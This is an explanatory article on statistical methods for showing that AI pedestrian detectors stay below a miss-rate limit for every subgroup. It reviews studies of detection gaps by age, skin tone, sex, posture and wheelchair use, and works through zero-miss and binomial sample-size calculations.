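# Statistical standards for showing that safety-critical AI works for rare groups of people

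## What does it mean to show that a system is safe for every group?

A safety-critical AI system is one whose mistakes can injure or kill people, such as the software that finds pedestrians for an automated car. Researchers usually report this software's average performance on a large collection of street images, but the average can be excellent even when the software fails some small group of people far too often. A group, or subgroup, is any set of people who share a trait, such as age, skin tone or wheelchair use, or a combination of traits. To show that a system is safe for every group, a tester has to rule out a failure rate above a stated limit for each group separately. Much of the relevant statistics comes from medicine, where researchers have long had to work out how many patients they need to support a claim. The task is harder here because both the failures and some of the groups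 are rare.

### From boxes to a miss rate

A pedestrian detector takes in an image and returns a list of rectangles, or bounding boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. To grade it, human annotators draw their own box around every person in the image, and a program compares the two sets. The usual measure of agreement is "intersection over union": the area two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, a study of eight detectors, follow the common convention that a person counts as detected if a detector's box scores above 50% on this measure. The miss rate is then the share of people present whom the detector fails to find:

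miss rate = people missed / (people detected + people missed)

The procedure matches boxes to people one to one, so a single large box around two friends walking together cannot count for both. It also uses a confidence threshold, the score below which the system ignores a box. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, varied this threshold on a set of about 195,000 pedestrians. As it rose from 0 to 0.75, the miss rate rose from 7% to 61% for one detector (ALFNet) and from 1.2% to 10.8% for another (Cascade R-CNN). A miss rate therefore means little until the developer fixes the threshold. A very low threshold reduces misses but makes the car brake for people who are not there.

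It also matters which people are counted. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, argue that missing someone in a distant crowd is less serious than missing someone directly in front of the car. They calculated that a car at 30 km/h needs about 22 metres to stop, and used that distance to separate foreground from background. The standard test set they used had 348 clearly visible pedestrians in the foreground and 1,269 in the background, and the usual benchmark score mostly reflected performance on background pedestrians.

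Now suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector faces 10,000 people, of whom 2% use wheelchairs.

| | People | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 80 | 0.8% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

The overall miss rate is 1%, but the system misses one wheelchair user in ten. Worse, the overall rate barely changes when results for the small group change. If a software update doubled the misses among wheelchair users from 20 to 40 and cut everyone else's from 80 to 60, the overall rate would stay at 1%.

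### Three claims that sound alike

After splitting the results by group, a tester might report that she detected no gap in miss rate between two groups, that the gap is smaller than a margin she set beforehand, or that each group's miss rate is below a safety limit. People often treat one of these claims as if it were another, and they usually start from "no gap detected", which is the weakest of the three.

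A standard significance test assumes that two groups have equal miss rates and rejects that assumption only if chance alone would rarely produce a difference as large as the one observed. When a group is small, chance often produces large differences, so even a large observed difference may not be enough to reject the assumption. Li and colleagues found no significant difference on average between 789 dark-skinned and 2,724 light-skinned pedestrians, whose average miss rates were 29.7% and 30.2%. For a single detector with those rates, groups of that size give a 95% confidence interval from about 3 percentage points worse for dark-skinned people to about 4 points worse for light-skinned people. Such a result does not rule out about three extra misses per hundred dark-skinned pedestrians.

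Medical statisticians have warned for decades against treating a non-significant result as evidence of no difference. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although the investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference they cared about. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. In another of Altman and Bland's examples, only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack reached significance, but the trials taken together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022) found that poor interpretation of non-significant results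 was still common in randomized trials published after 2016.

For very small groups, the test cannot detect a disparity whatever the data look like. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) call this the "no-power" zone in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. Their example is software that grants or refuses people something. If it refuses 90% of the whole population, the test cannot find a significant disparity in a group of fewer than 35 people, even if all of them are refused.

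Oddly, some methods still base a certificate on this claim. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) certifies a model if the confidence intervals computed for the groups contain a disparity of zero. These intervals are wider when there is less data, so a model is easier to certify when its developer tests it less.

Choosing a margin in advance fixes this particular fault. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) evaluates software that helps decide whether a health insurer will approve a treatment. It uses the significance test only as a first screen, because failing to find a difference does not show that groups are similar. Its main assessment compares a confidence interval with a tolerance band chosen beforehand. If a tester requires the whole interval to fit inside the band, a small sample makes it harder for the developer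 to pass, as it should, because smaller samples give wider intervals.

A small gap between groups does not show that the system is safe for them. Two groups with miss rates of 10% have no gap between them, but both are far above a limit of 0.1%. If one group's rate is 0.01% and another's is 0.09%, both are below that limit, even though the second group runs nine times the risk. That inequality may be objectionable, and it should be tested separately. A safety limit is a standard of sufficiency, which requires that everyone get enough, rather than equality, which requires that everyone get the same. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction from political philosophy.

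The limit also has to be the same for every group. Himmelreich and colleagues criticise an earlier proposal, by Kearns and colleagues, to multiply each group's disparity by the group's share of the population before comparing it with a tolerance. The weighting makes estimation easier, but with a tolerance of 0.01 it leaves any group that makes up less than 1% of the population unprotected, since a system could fail every member of the group and stay within the tolerance. A developer could also improve the score by collecting less data about the group.

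### Reversing the burden of proof

The tester must choose what to assume before seeing the data. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, describe the usual audit, where the starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that unfairness is within tolerance and the auditor must find enough evidence to reject it. That suits an outside auditor who wants to prove an accusation. Singh and colleagues note that someone who wants to conclude that a model is fair may prefer to switch the hypotheses. Certification requires this switch, so the tester starts by assuming that the system is unsafe for the group and must find enough evidence to reject that assumption.

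Himmelreich and colleagues call the two set-ups the optimist's and the pessimist's model. Suppose a system must be right for at least 70% of the people in each group, and the test includes 50 people from one group. Under their formulas, the optimist, who presumes the system is fair, will accept it if it gets 30 of the 50 right (60%), while the pessimist will require 40 (80%). If the test includes 1,000 people from the group, the pass marks are 676 (67.6%) and 724 (72.4%). The starting assumption therefore makes only a modest difference for large groups but largely determines the result for small ones. The optimist's rule also gives a developer with a bad system a reason to test few people, while the pessimist's rule gives a developer with a good system a reason to test many.

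The terms for the two possible errors change places along with the hypotheses, which can confuse anyone who reads across the literature. In the audit that Singh and colleagues describe, alpha limits the chance of declaring a fair model unfair, and power is the chance of catching an unfair one. In certification:

- False approval means certifying a group as safe when its true miss rate exceeds the safety limit. Alpha is the highest probability of false approval that the test allows, commonly 5%.
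- Power is the probability that a system which is in fact safe passes the test. A test with low power puts few pedestrians at risk, but it turns away good systems.

The tester's main tool is the upper confidence bound, the highest miss rate still compatible with the results at a stated confidence level. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors, and at the lowest confidence threshold, 37 of them found all 348 foreground pedestrians. The 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate for each of those 37 is 0.86%, because a detector that misses 0.86% of such people would still find all 348 about one time in twenty. A detector that misses 0.3% would do so about 35% of the time. These figures treat the 348 as a random sample of the people a car will meet, which is a generous assumption.

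A system should be approved for a group only if the 95% upper confidence bound for that group lies below the safety limit. An unsafe system then has at most a 5% chance of approval, and this chance is much smaller for a system far above the limit than for one just over it.

### From missed frames to missed encounters

The counts so far are of people in still images. But a car approaches a person over several seconds, and its sensors record many images, or frames, on the way. The unit that matters for safety is the encounter, meaning one approach of the vehicle to one person. An encounter counts as a miss if the vehicle does not detect the person in time to brake.

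The difference can be very large. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) analyzed an automated car approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. Its detector processes ten frames of laser-scanner data per second. A second program, the tracker, remembers objects from frame to frame and drops one only after nine consecutive misses. Braking must then lapse for about half a second, or five more frames, before a crash becomes unavoidable. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames out of the 55 or so in a full approach. In ordinary scenes the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of frames, which the paper raised to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. At that rate, if misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more is about 1 in 87,000 per approach.

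In their data, the detector did slightly better on crowded scenes, missing 4.5% of frames, but there were only 67 such frames. Allowing for sampling error raised the frame miss rate to 11%, and the bound per approach came out at about 1 in 485, roughly 180 times worse. Crowded scenes made up about 4% of the total but contributed most of the combined risk bound, simply because there were so few of them to test on.

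Independence between frames is a large assumption. Salay and colleagues accept it for typical cars but expect it to fail for unusual ones, where a detector that misses the object once will probably keep missing it. In the extreme case, a detector misses 5% of frames because it never recognises one object in twenty. It then also misses the object in 5% of encounters, and a tracker cannot reduce that rate. The same worry applies to people, probably most of all to those who look unlike the people in the training images, because a feature such as a wheelchair keeps the same shape from frame to frame.

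Simulations support this. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car followed another vehicle while the researchers varied the errors in its perception. Detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only until the detection rate reached about 75%. The length of the longest gap in detection had a much larger effect. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), Salvi, Trapp and Weiss use the same tracker figures for a camera-based detector, but avoid the problem by assuming that every hazardous missed frame ends in a crash. This assumption is conservative for the case they study, but it leaves out most of the safety benefit a tracker might provide.

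Frame-by-frame scores can also mislead in the other direction, by making a system look safer than it is. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the end. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and did not predict her path correctly. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds remained. A frame-by-frame score could record many successes in that approach, but a test of whole encounters would have to record a failure, because the system never had a detection it could act on in time.

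The running example therefore counts encounters. It is a pedestrian detector with a safety limit of 0.1%, meaning that it may miss no more than one encounter in 1,000 in any group, however well it does in the others. This round figure is rather lenient, since a car with ten encounters a day would miss someone about every hundred days at that rate. The detector's true miss rate is 0.02%, or one encounter in 5,000, which is a fifth of the limit, so it should pass. The tester doesn't know the true rate and has to decide from the encounters she can observe, allowing a 5% chance of false approval. She does this first for one group of people and then for twenty.

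## What do studies of pedestrian detection show?

The first studies comparing how well modern detectors find different groups of pedestrians appeared in 2019. Most later studies have used the same method, in which researchers run freely available detectors on still photographs of streets and label the people in them by age, sex or skin tone. Researchers have repeatedly found that detectors miss children much more often than adults. The finding that detectors miss dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people got at least as much publicity but has held up much less well.

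### Skin tone and age in 2019

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) studied skin tone using BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 images filmed from cars in New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. They sorted pedestrians by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to predict how easily skin burns, and counted types 1 to 3 as light and 4 to 6 as dark. Their first attempt at labelling failed because, in small images, individual annotators gave the same pedestrian different labels on different occasions. They then kept only people whose bounding box covered at least 10,000 pixels (roughly 70 by 140), which left 387 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned people in the images they used for testing.

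The study reported average precision rather than miss rates. This score combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its boxes are wrong, over all confidence thresholds, and higher is better. When a box had to overlap the annotators' box by 75%, eight detectors averaged 67.1% for light-skinned people and 55.9% for dark-skinned people. At the usual standard of 50%, the averages were 92.0% and 91.4%. So the detectors found dark-skinned people nearly as often as light-skinned people but drew less accurate boxes around them. A badly placed box could affect how a car responds, for instance by making someone in the road seem to be on the kerb, but this is a different error from missing the person.

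Wilson and colleagues estimated that their score for dark-skinned people was accurate only to within 17 points, and that confirming a gap of 5 points would have taken 4,000 dark-skinned and 12,000 light-skinned people. They knew of no academic collection that large. The gap at the strict standard appeared in every detector they tried, and also when they tested on the larger set of training images, which gave them some confidence. But in the main comparison every detector was tested on the same 100 dark-skinned people. If those people happened to be standing where they were hard to detect, all the detectors would have scored lower.

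*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) compared 33 detection methods on 589 boxes marking pedestrians in an older set of urban photographs. Brandão labelled every box himself. Only 7% of the boxes, or about 40, contained children. Of the 33 methods, 27 missed children more often than adults, including all of the 24 most accurate. The miss rate for children was higher by an average of 4 percentage points across all the methods and 7 across the best 24. (The paper prints these as "0.04" and "0.07 percentage points", but they are fractions.) The methods also missed women more often than men, by 1 point on average, but this difference was not significant.

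Brandão's significance test has the same weakness as the argument from consistency. It compares the scores of 33 methods on the same 40 or so children, so it shows whether the methods agree about those children, but not whether another 40 would fare as badly. Few of the methods resemble current ones, since almost all detectors now use deep networks and Brandão classes only two of the 33 as deep networks.

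In his results, the most accurate method missed children almost twice as often as adults, but it still found more of the children than the second most accurate method did. A company that chose the detector with the smallest gap between the two groups might therefore have picked one that was worse for both children and adults.

### Eight detectors and a result that vanished

*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), later retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, reports a much larger test. It covered four general-purpose detectors, which also look for cars and traffic lights, and four built only for pedestrians. The images came from four test sets: CityPersons, a day set and a night set from EuroCity Persons, and BDD100K. Two annotators labelled apparent age and sex, and a third settled disagreements. They labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing blocking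 the view, because smaller or hidden people are hard to classify. This gave 19,524 adults and 591 children, and 8,805 men and 7,265 women.

In the 2024 revision of the study, the eight detectors missed an average of 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, a gap of about 20 points. For a single detector with those rates, groups of this size would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16 to 24 points for the gap, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The first version reported a similar gap of 19.67 points, with significantly worse results for children in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and test set. Brandão's results, from different photographs and mostly older methods, also support the disadvantage for children, making it the best-supported finding in this literature.

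For skin tone, the first version reported average miss rates of 38.58% for dark-skinned people and 31.05% for light-skinned people, a gap of 7.52 points. The revision reported a gap of 0.44 points, with light-skinned people missed slightly more often. The first version's results for each detector help explain the change.

| Detector (first version) | Adults missed | Children missed | Light-skinned missed | Dark-skinned missed |
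|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 26.9% | 53.0% | 8.1% | 38.8% |
| RetinaNet | 20.9% | 48.9% | 10.8% | 38.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 6.9% | 28.3% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 7.9% | 30.8% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 42.6% | 44.0% |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 59.7% | 59.4% |

Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, produced nearly all of the 7.52-point gap. Without them, the average gap is about a quarter of a point. Between the two versions, the average miss rate for light-skinned people changed by less than 1 point, while the rate for dark-skinned people fell by about 9. Across eight detectors, that fall adds up to about 71 points. YOLOX and RetinaNet would account for it if their miss rates for dark-skinned people dropped from 39% to 3% or 4%, in line with the other two general-purpose detectors. Because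 both versions used the same people, the most likely explanation is a correction to those two detectors' results, after which several of the general-purpose detectors miss light-skinned people more often than dark-skinned people.

In the first version, Li and colleagues had used the same two results to warn that "one-stage" detectors, which find and classify objects in a single step, discriminate against dark-skinned people in particular. YOLOX and RetinaNet are both one-stage detectors. The introduction to *Unveiling the Blind Spots* still lists "significant bias across different age and skin tone groups", wording left over from the earlier finding, but two sentences later it gives the gap for skin tone as 0.44%.

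The old figure also remains in a King's College London press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), which gives a difference of just over 7.5% and attributes it to training images that show too few dark-skinned people. That explanation is reasonable, but the revised results no longer show the gap. Khoshkdahan and colleagues misreport another figure, crediting Wilson and colleagues with finding 2.8% lower precision for dark-skinned people in low light. The 2.8-point gap is for one detector with day and night combined. At night, that detector scored higher for dark-skinned people, though there were only 15 of them.

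Skin tone may still make a difference. Li and colleagues took their skin-tone labels from Wilson and colleagues, so the two studies largely rest on the same few thousand people in the same American images. Those people all had large bounding boxes, and at least two of three annotators had to agree on their skin tone. The agreement rule excluded 1,466 of the 4,979 training pedestrians who were large enough, some of them because the annotators couldn't tell their skin tone. A detector might well miss people whose skin tone is hard to make out in a dark photograph, and neither study provides evidence about them.

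The overall gap between women and men was small in both versions, a little over 1 percentage point. In the first version, women fared worse only at night. The detectors missed 20.0% of women and 20.2% of men by day, and 40.1% of women and 36.6% of men by night. All eight detectors did worse on women in the EuroCity night images. The revision also reports that women fare worse in dark and low-contrast images. Nobody has explained this convincingly. Women are shorter on average and so have smaller bounding boxes, but that is also true by day, when the detectors did not miss more women than men.

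### Size, darkness and place

Detectors may miss children more often than adults because children are smaller. A small bounding box contains fewer pixels, and detectors are known to do badly on small boxes. Li and colleagues found that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have smaller boxes. This suggests that size matters, but it does not rule out other causes, such as having too few children in the training images. Brandão mentions another possible cause, that children move differently from adults: they run, play and bend down to pick things up.

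The children's results also show how mixing scenes can distort an average. In the revision, the gap between children and adults was 22.45 points by day and 25.48 points by night, but only 20.14 points across all images. Everyone is harder to find at night, and the EuroCity night set holds 21% of the labelled adults but only 12% of the children, so difficult images count for more in the adults' overall average.

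A confounder is a factor, such as darkness, that affects the miss rate and is more common in one group's images. Wilson and colleagues checked two possible confounders. When they removed partly hidden people, the gap in average precision at the strict standard grew from about 11 points to 12.5. When they used only daylight images, the gap was about the same as for all images. They concluded that neither factor explained the gap.

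Sudhakar, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) developed a more general method in *ICON²*. To find which factors could account for a gap between groups, they first calculate how the detector would score in each group if the groups differed only in one factor, such as their mix of object sizes. They then hold the most promising factor fixed, for example by comparing small objects with small objects and large with large, and measure how much of the gap remains.

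Sudhakar and colleagues used neighbourhood income in New York as their test case, inferring it from the location of each BDD100K image. The detector did worst in high-income areas, where average precision for pedestrians was 29.7%, compared with 37.3% in middle-income areas and 38.6% in low-income areas. The best explanation seemed to be that people were partly hidden more often in some areas than in others, but holding this fixed reduced the spread between areas only from 4.80 points to 4.45. Holding box size fixed increased it to 5.89. Most of the pedestrian spread therefore remains unexplained, whereas size accounted for about half the spread for cars. The study had too few images to hold two factors fixed at once, and it measured the income of the neighbourhood, which may differ from the incomes of the people walking there.

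An engineer needs to know why a detector misses certain people to fix the problem. If it misses children because their boxes are small, a sharper camera may help, but if the training images contain too few children, she should collect more images of them. Wilson and colleagues tried a simple remedy for underrepresentation by making mistakes on dark-skinned people count three times as much during training. Average precision at the strict standard rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for dark-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for light-skinned people, so the gap shrank only slightly, from 6.3 to 5.1 percentage points.

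A safety limit, by contrast, concerns how often the system misses the children it actually meets, and a child missed for being small is in as much danger as one missed for any other reason. Adjusting for size would be misleading, because a detector could treat equal boxes identically and still be much more dangerous to children. Suppose a child is 1.1 metres tall and an adult is 1.75 metres tall. Their boxes in the image are equally tall when the child is 25 metres away and the adult is 40 metres away. If the car needs 22 metres to stop, it must detect the child almost at once but still has time to detect the adult.

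The tester does need to remove confounders that come from how she collected her images. Sudhakar and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the images from low-income areas were taken at night, possibly because of how the images were collected. If a test contains more night scenes for one group than that group meets on real roads, the group's measured miss rate will be too high. The tester should match the lighting, distances and traffic in the test to each group's real encounters, and leave in any differences that belong to the people themselves.

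### Posture and wheelchairs

The largest study of differences between pedestrians, by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, is about posture. It used 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. Annotators had already marked up to 17 joints on each person, so a program could work out whether someone's legs were together, whether an elbow was bent, and which way the person was facing. The study's eight detectors included versions of YOLOv12, which was released in 2025 and is much newer than any detector in the studies of age and skin tone.

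At a confidence threshold of 0.25, where the average miss rate was about 22%, the detectors missed people with their legs together 6.8 percentage points more often than people in mid-stride. They missed people with straight arms 4.9 points more often than people with a bent elbow. They also missed people seen from the side 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind, and 3.0 points more often than people seen from the front. This is worrying because someone crossing in front of a car is usually side-on to it. Concealing a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 4.7 points for concealing the eyes, ears or nose.

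Small bounding boxes do not explain these differences. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis with only people taller than 110 pixels, about half of the total, every difference kept its direction and roughly its size.

They also trained one YOLOv12 model further on pedestrian images, which made it fairer on most attributes. At the strictest threshold, 0.75, the disadvantage for people with their legs together fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points. But the disadvantage for people seen from the side, compared with people seen from behind, grew from 7.7 to 11.5 points. A repair can help one group and widen the gap for another, so a tester cannot reuse old results for groups the repair did not target.

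A detector that misses a walking person may detect them a moment later, when their pose has changed. A wheelchair looks much the same throughout an encounter, so the detector may keep missing it. Data on how often detectors miss wheelchair users in traffic are only beginning to appear.

*Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes the image collections available at the time. The main one has more than 17,000 images of people with wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames, all taken indoors in places such as hospitals. Another has 5,819 images. *PMMA* (2026) adds more than 28,000 images in nine categories of pedestrians with mobility aids and tests seven detectors on them. This is an improvement on collections that label everyone as "pedestrian". However, the PMMA images are video frames, recorded at up to 15 a second. At the full rate, 28,000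 frames would make up about half an hour of video, so the number of separate encounters must be far smaller than the number of images.

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) tests models that identify a passenger's type of wheelchair so that an automated vehicle can accommodate it. The 467 test images came from 192 separate groups of photographs, and the models did well on clear images but worse on strongly blurred ones. Classifying a wheelchair that is already in the picture is a different task from detecting its user in the road, but the result suggests that tests on clear photographs will overstate how well a system works in rain or with a dirty lens.

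### Deciding to stop

A car can detect a pedestrian and still fail to give way. In a 2015 field study in the United States by Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, Black pedestrians waited about 32% longer than white pedestrians for human drivers to give way at crossings. Some researchers now propose to let general-purpose AI models, which learn from text and images produced by people, make driving decisions.

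Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test called FairYield in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*. They turned street photographs into 3,157 written descriptions of a pedestrian about to cross and deleted any mention of the person's traits. They then added one or two traits at a time and had four language models choose whether the car should stop. Everything else stayed the same, so a change in the answer had to come from the added words. This isolates the effect of a trait much better than comparing photographs of different people.

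Three of the four models nearly always stopped. The fourth, Qwen-3, stopped in about 70% of cases for a typical group, 92% for pedestrians whose sex was not mentioned, and 61% for those described as female. It stopped only 10% of the time for pedestrians described as paralysed. The other models also stopped less often for this group, though Llama-3.1 still did so 95% of the time. Confusion may explain part of this drop, since it is strange to read that a paralysed pedestrian is stepping into the road, but driving on when confused is still unsafe.

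Models that work from images were harder to test, because no two photographs differ only in the person shown. Yoldas and colleagues had each model predict the pedestrian's traits and, separately, decide whether to stop. They counted only images in which the model had already classified the person as intending to cross and the car as needing to stop. Even in these images, the models typically chose to stop only 1% to 30% of the time. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the people it classified as having fair white skin and none of those it classified as having very dark skin. Stopping rates this low would make the models unusable for driving, regardless of bias. The traits are also the model's own predictions, which may depend on the scene as much as on the person.

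Apart from GPT-4o, the models were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They answered questions about single moments and did not drive a car, so the percentages don't indicate how a real vehicle would behave. The study does show that even perfect detection would not establish that a car is safe for every group. In the running example, an encounter counts as a miss only if the detector fails, so a certificate based on that example would also need a test of what the car does after it detects a pedestrian.

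### From research detectors to cars on the road

Tests of complete cars avoid some of these problems because they record whether the car hits something. In 2019 the American Automobile Association tested the automatic emergency brakes of four ordinary saloon cars. At 20 mph in daylight, the cars hit an adult dummy crossing the road in 60% of runs and a child dummy darting out from between two parked cars in 89%. The test doesn't show how much of this 29-point gap is due to the dummy being a child, because the child dummy also appeared later and from behind an obstacle.

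In 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, ran a better-controlled comparison, using the same dummy and road and changing only the clothes. Two of the three cars hit the dummy in more than four-fifths of the night-time runs. Reflective strips of the kind that roadworkers wear did not help those two cars and often made them perform worse. The third car hit the dummy only once. A list of groups based on age, sex and skin tone would not include roadworkers, and it would have been hard to guess beforehand that their safety clothing was a problem.

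Both tests used human-driven cars with emergency braking systems. There is less public evidence about fully automated vehicles, and researchers disagree about how far the results for research detectors apply to them. In the press release from King's College London, Jie Zhang, one of Li's co-authors, says that carmakers do not publish the details of their detection software, but that it usually builds on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" it has the same problems. Building on the same systems only weakly supports that conclusion, because a company may start from a public detector and then train it on far more images. Even the public detectors in the table above differ widely, with Faster R-CNN missing 28% of children and PRNet missing 61%.

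Brandão was more cautious, pointing out that automated vehicles commonly use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and does not depend on daylight, and that they capture many images of the same pedestrian while approaching. Both should greatly reduce the miss rate, but they may not remove the difference between groups.

Suppose the camera misses 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, as in the revised study, and a second sensor misses 1% of each group (an invented figure), independently of the camera. Both sensors together would then miss 0.44% of children and 0.24% of adults. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 0.2, but children are still almost twice as likely to be missed, and both rates are above a limit of 0.1%. If small bodies are also harder for the second sensor to detect, so that it misses 3% of children, the combined miss rate for children rises to 1.3%, more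 than five times the rate for adults.

In the table, the two most accurate detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, missed children about four times as often as adults. The four pedestrian detectors missed far more people, but their ratio was only about 1.4. Eight detectors are too few to establish that more accurate detectors generally have higher ratios. But it would not be surprising if developers who work to improve average accuracy mostly improved it for adults, who make up 97% of the people in these test sets.

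Studies of research detectors can therefore help a tester decide which groups to examine. Children clearly belong on the list, as do women at night. Wheelchair users belong on it because so little is known about them. The miss rates are of almost no use for certification. They count misses in single images, mostly by detectors that are several years old, and range from a few per cent to more than 60%, whereas the running example allows one missed encounter in a thousand. These studies can't show whether a vehicle meets that limit for children or exceeds it many times over.

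## How many people must be tested in each group?

To certify the detector in the running example for one group, a tester needs roughly 3,000 to 6,300 encounters with its members. The lower figure is enough only if the detector misses nobody, while the higher one allows two misses. Neither figure depends on the group's size in the population, so a tester needs as many encounters with wheelchair users as with any other group. For comparison, the best evidence on children comes from 591 labelled children in photographs.

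### If the detector misses nobody

The simplest plan fixes the number of encounters in advance and approves the detector only if it detects the person in every one. If the true miss rate is p, the detector succeeds in one encounter with probability 1 − p, and in n independent encounters with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester wants an unsafe detector to have at most a probability alpha of such a perfect run. The unsafe detectors most likely to manage it are those just over the safety limit, so she sets p equal to the limit and solves for n:

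(1 − p)^n = alpha, and therefore n = ln(alpha) / ln(1 − p)

With a limit of 0.1% and alpha of 5%, this is −2.9957 divided by −0.0010005, or 2,994.2, which she rounds up to 2,995.

When p is small, n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and that of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the underlying bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to tests that try to provoke harmful answers from AI models, where the arithmetic is the same with prompts in place of pedestrians.

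| Safety limit | Encounters without a miss, alpha 5% | Rule of three | Encounters without a miss, alpha 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 300 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30,000 | 46,050 |

Making the limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many encounters, but making alpha stricter adds far fewer, because the number required depends only on alpha's logarithm. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reports that the numerator grows only from about 3 to about 9 as alpha falls from 5% to 0.01%. A tester could make false approval 500 times less likely with about three times as many encounters, which will help when she has twenty groups to cover.

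Car makers already use a version of this rule. It appears in ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards caused by the limits of a car's sensors and software rather than by a broken part (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*). The standard's example concerns emergency brakes that act when nothing is there, and it counts kilometres instead of encounters. The standard does not prescribe a confidence level, but the example uses 67%, according to Betschinske and colleagues. At that level, the running example would require only about 1,100 encounters, but a detector right at the limit would pass one time in three.

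By the same rule, n encounters without a miss give a 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. The night-time set in the study by Li and colleagues contains 68 children. A detector that found all of them would have an upper bound of 4.3%, 43 times the limit in the running example. Finding all 591 children in the four test sets would give a bound of 0.5%, and finding all 789 dark-skinned people would give 0.4%.

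A perfect score on 68 children is weak evidence because almost any decent detector would achieve it. A detector with a miss rate of 0.02% would find all 68 in 98.6% of such tests, and one at the limit of 0.1% would do so in 93.4%, so the result hardly helps the tester tell them apart.

### Allowing a few misses

A zero-miss plan protects pedestrians, but it rejects many good detectors. The detector in the running example ought to pass, but with a miss rate of 0.02%, it has only a 55% chance (0.9998^2,995) of completing 2,995 encounters without a miss. To pass 80% of the time, a detector would need a miss rate of about 0.0075%, one-thirteenth of the limit.

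The plan also wrongly treats a single miss as decisive. In 2,995 encounters, the safe detector misses exactly one person 33% of the time, while a detector at the limit does so 15% of the time. One miss is therefore mild evidence that the detector is the safe one, because a detector at the limit would usually have missed more people. Kaur describes the same effect in tests of AI models, where a single failure can count in the system's favour if the test is long enough.

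Betschinske and colleagues warn against extending a test after an unlucky miss, because every extension gives an unsafe system another chance to pass. Suppose a tester plans 2,995 encounters and will accept the detector if it misses none. If it misses exactly one, the tester continues to 4,742 encounters in total and accepts the detector if there are no more misses. Either plan alone would approve a detector whose miss rate is exactly at the limit no more than 5% of the time, but together they approve it 7.6% of the time.

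She should instead decide before the test how many misses to allow. The number of misses in n independent encounters follows the binomial distribution, so the probability of at most c misses is

P(at most c) = sum, for k from 0 to c, of [n choose k] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Each term is the probability of exactly k misses, and "n choose k" counts the ways to choose which k encounters are missed. To allow two misses, the tester needs at least 6,294 encounters, the smallest n at which a detector at the limit has at most a 5% chance of two or fewer misses. That detector has a 0.18% chance of no misses, a 1.16% chance of one and a 3.65% chance of two, which add up to just under 5%. The safe detector has an 87% chance of passing.

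| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Power if the true miss rate is 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 55% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 75% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 87% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 93% |
| 4 | 9,151 | 96% |

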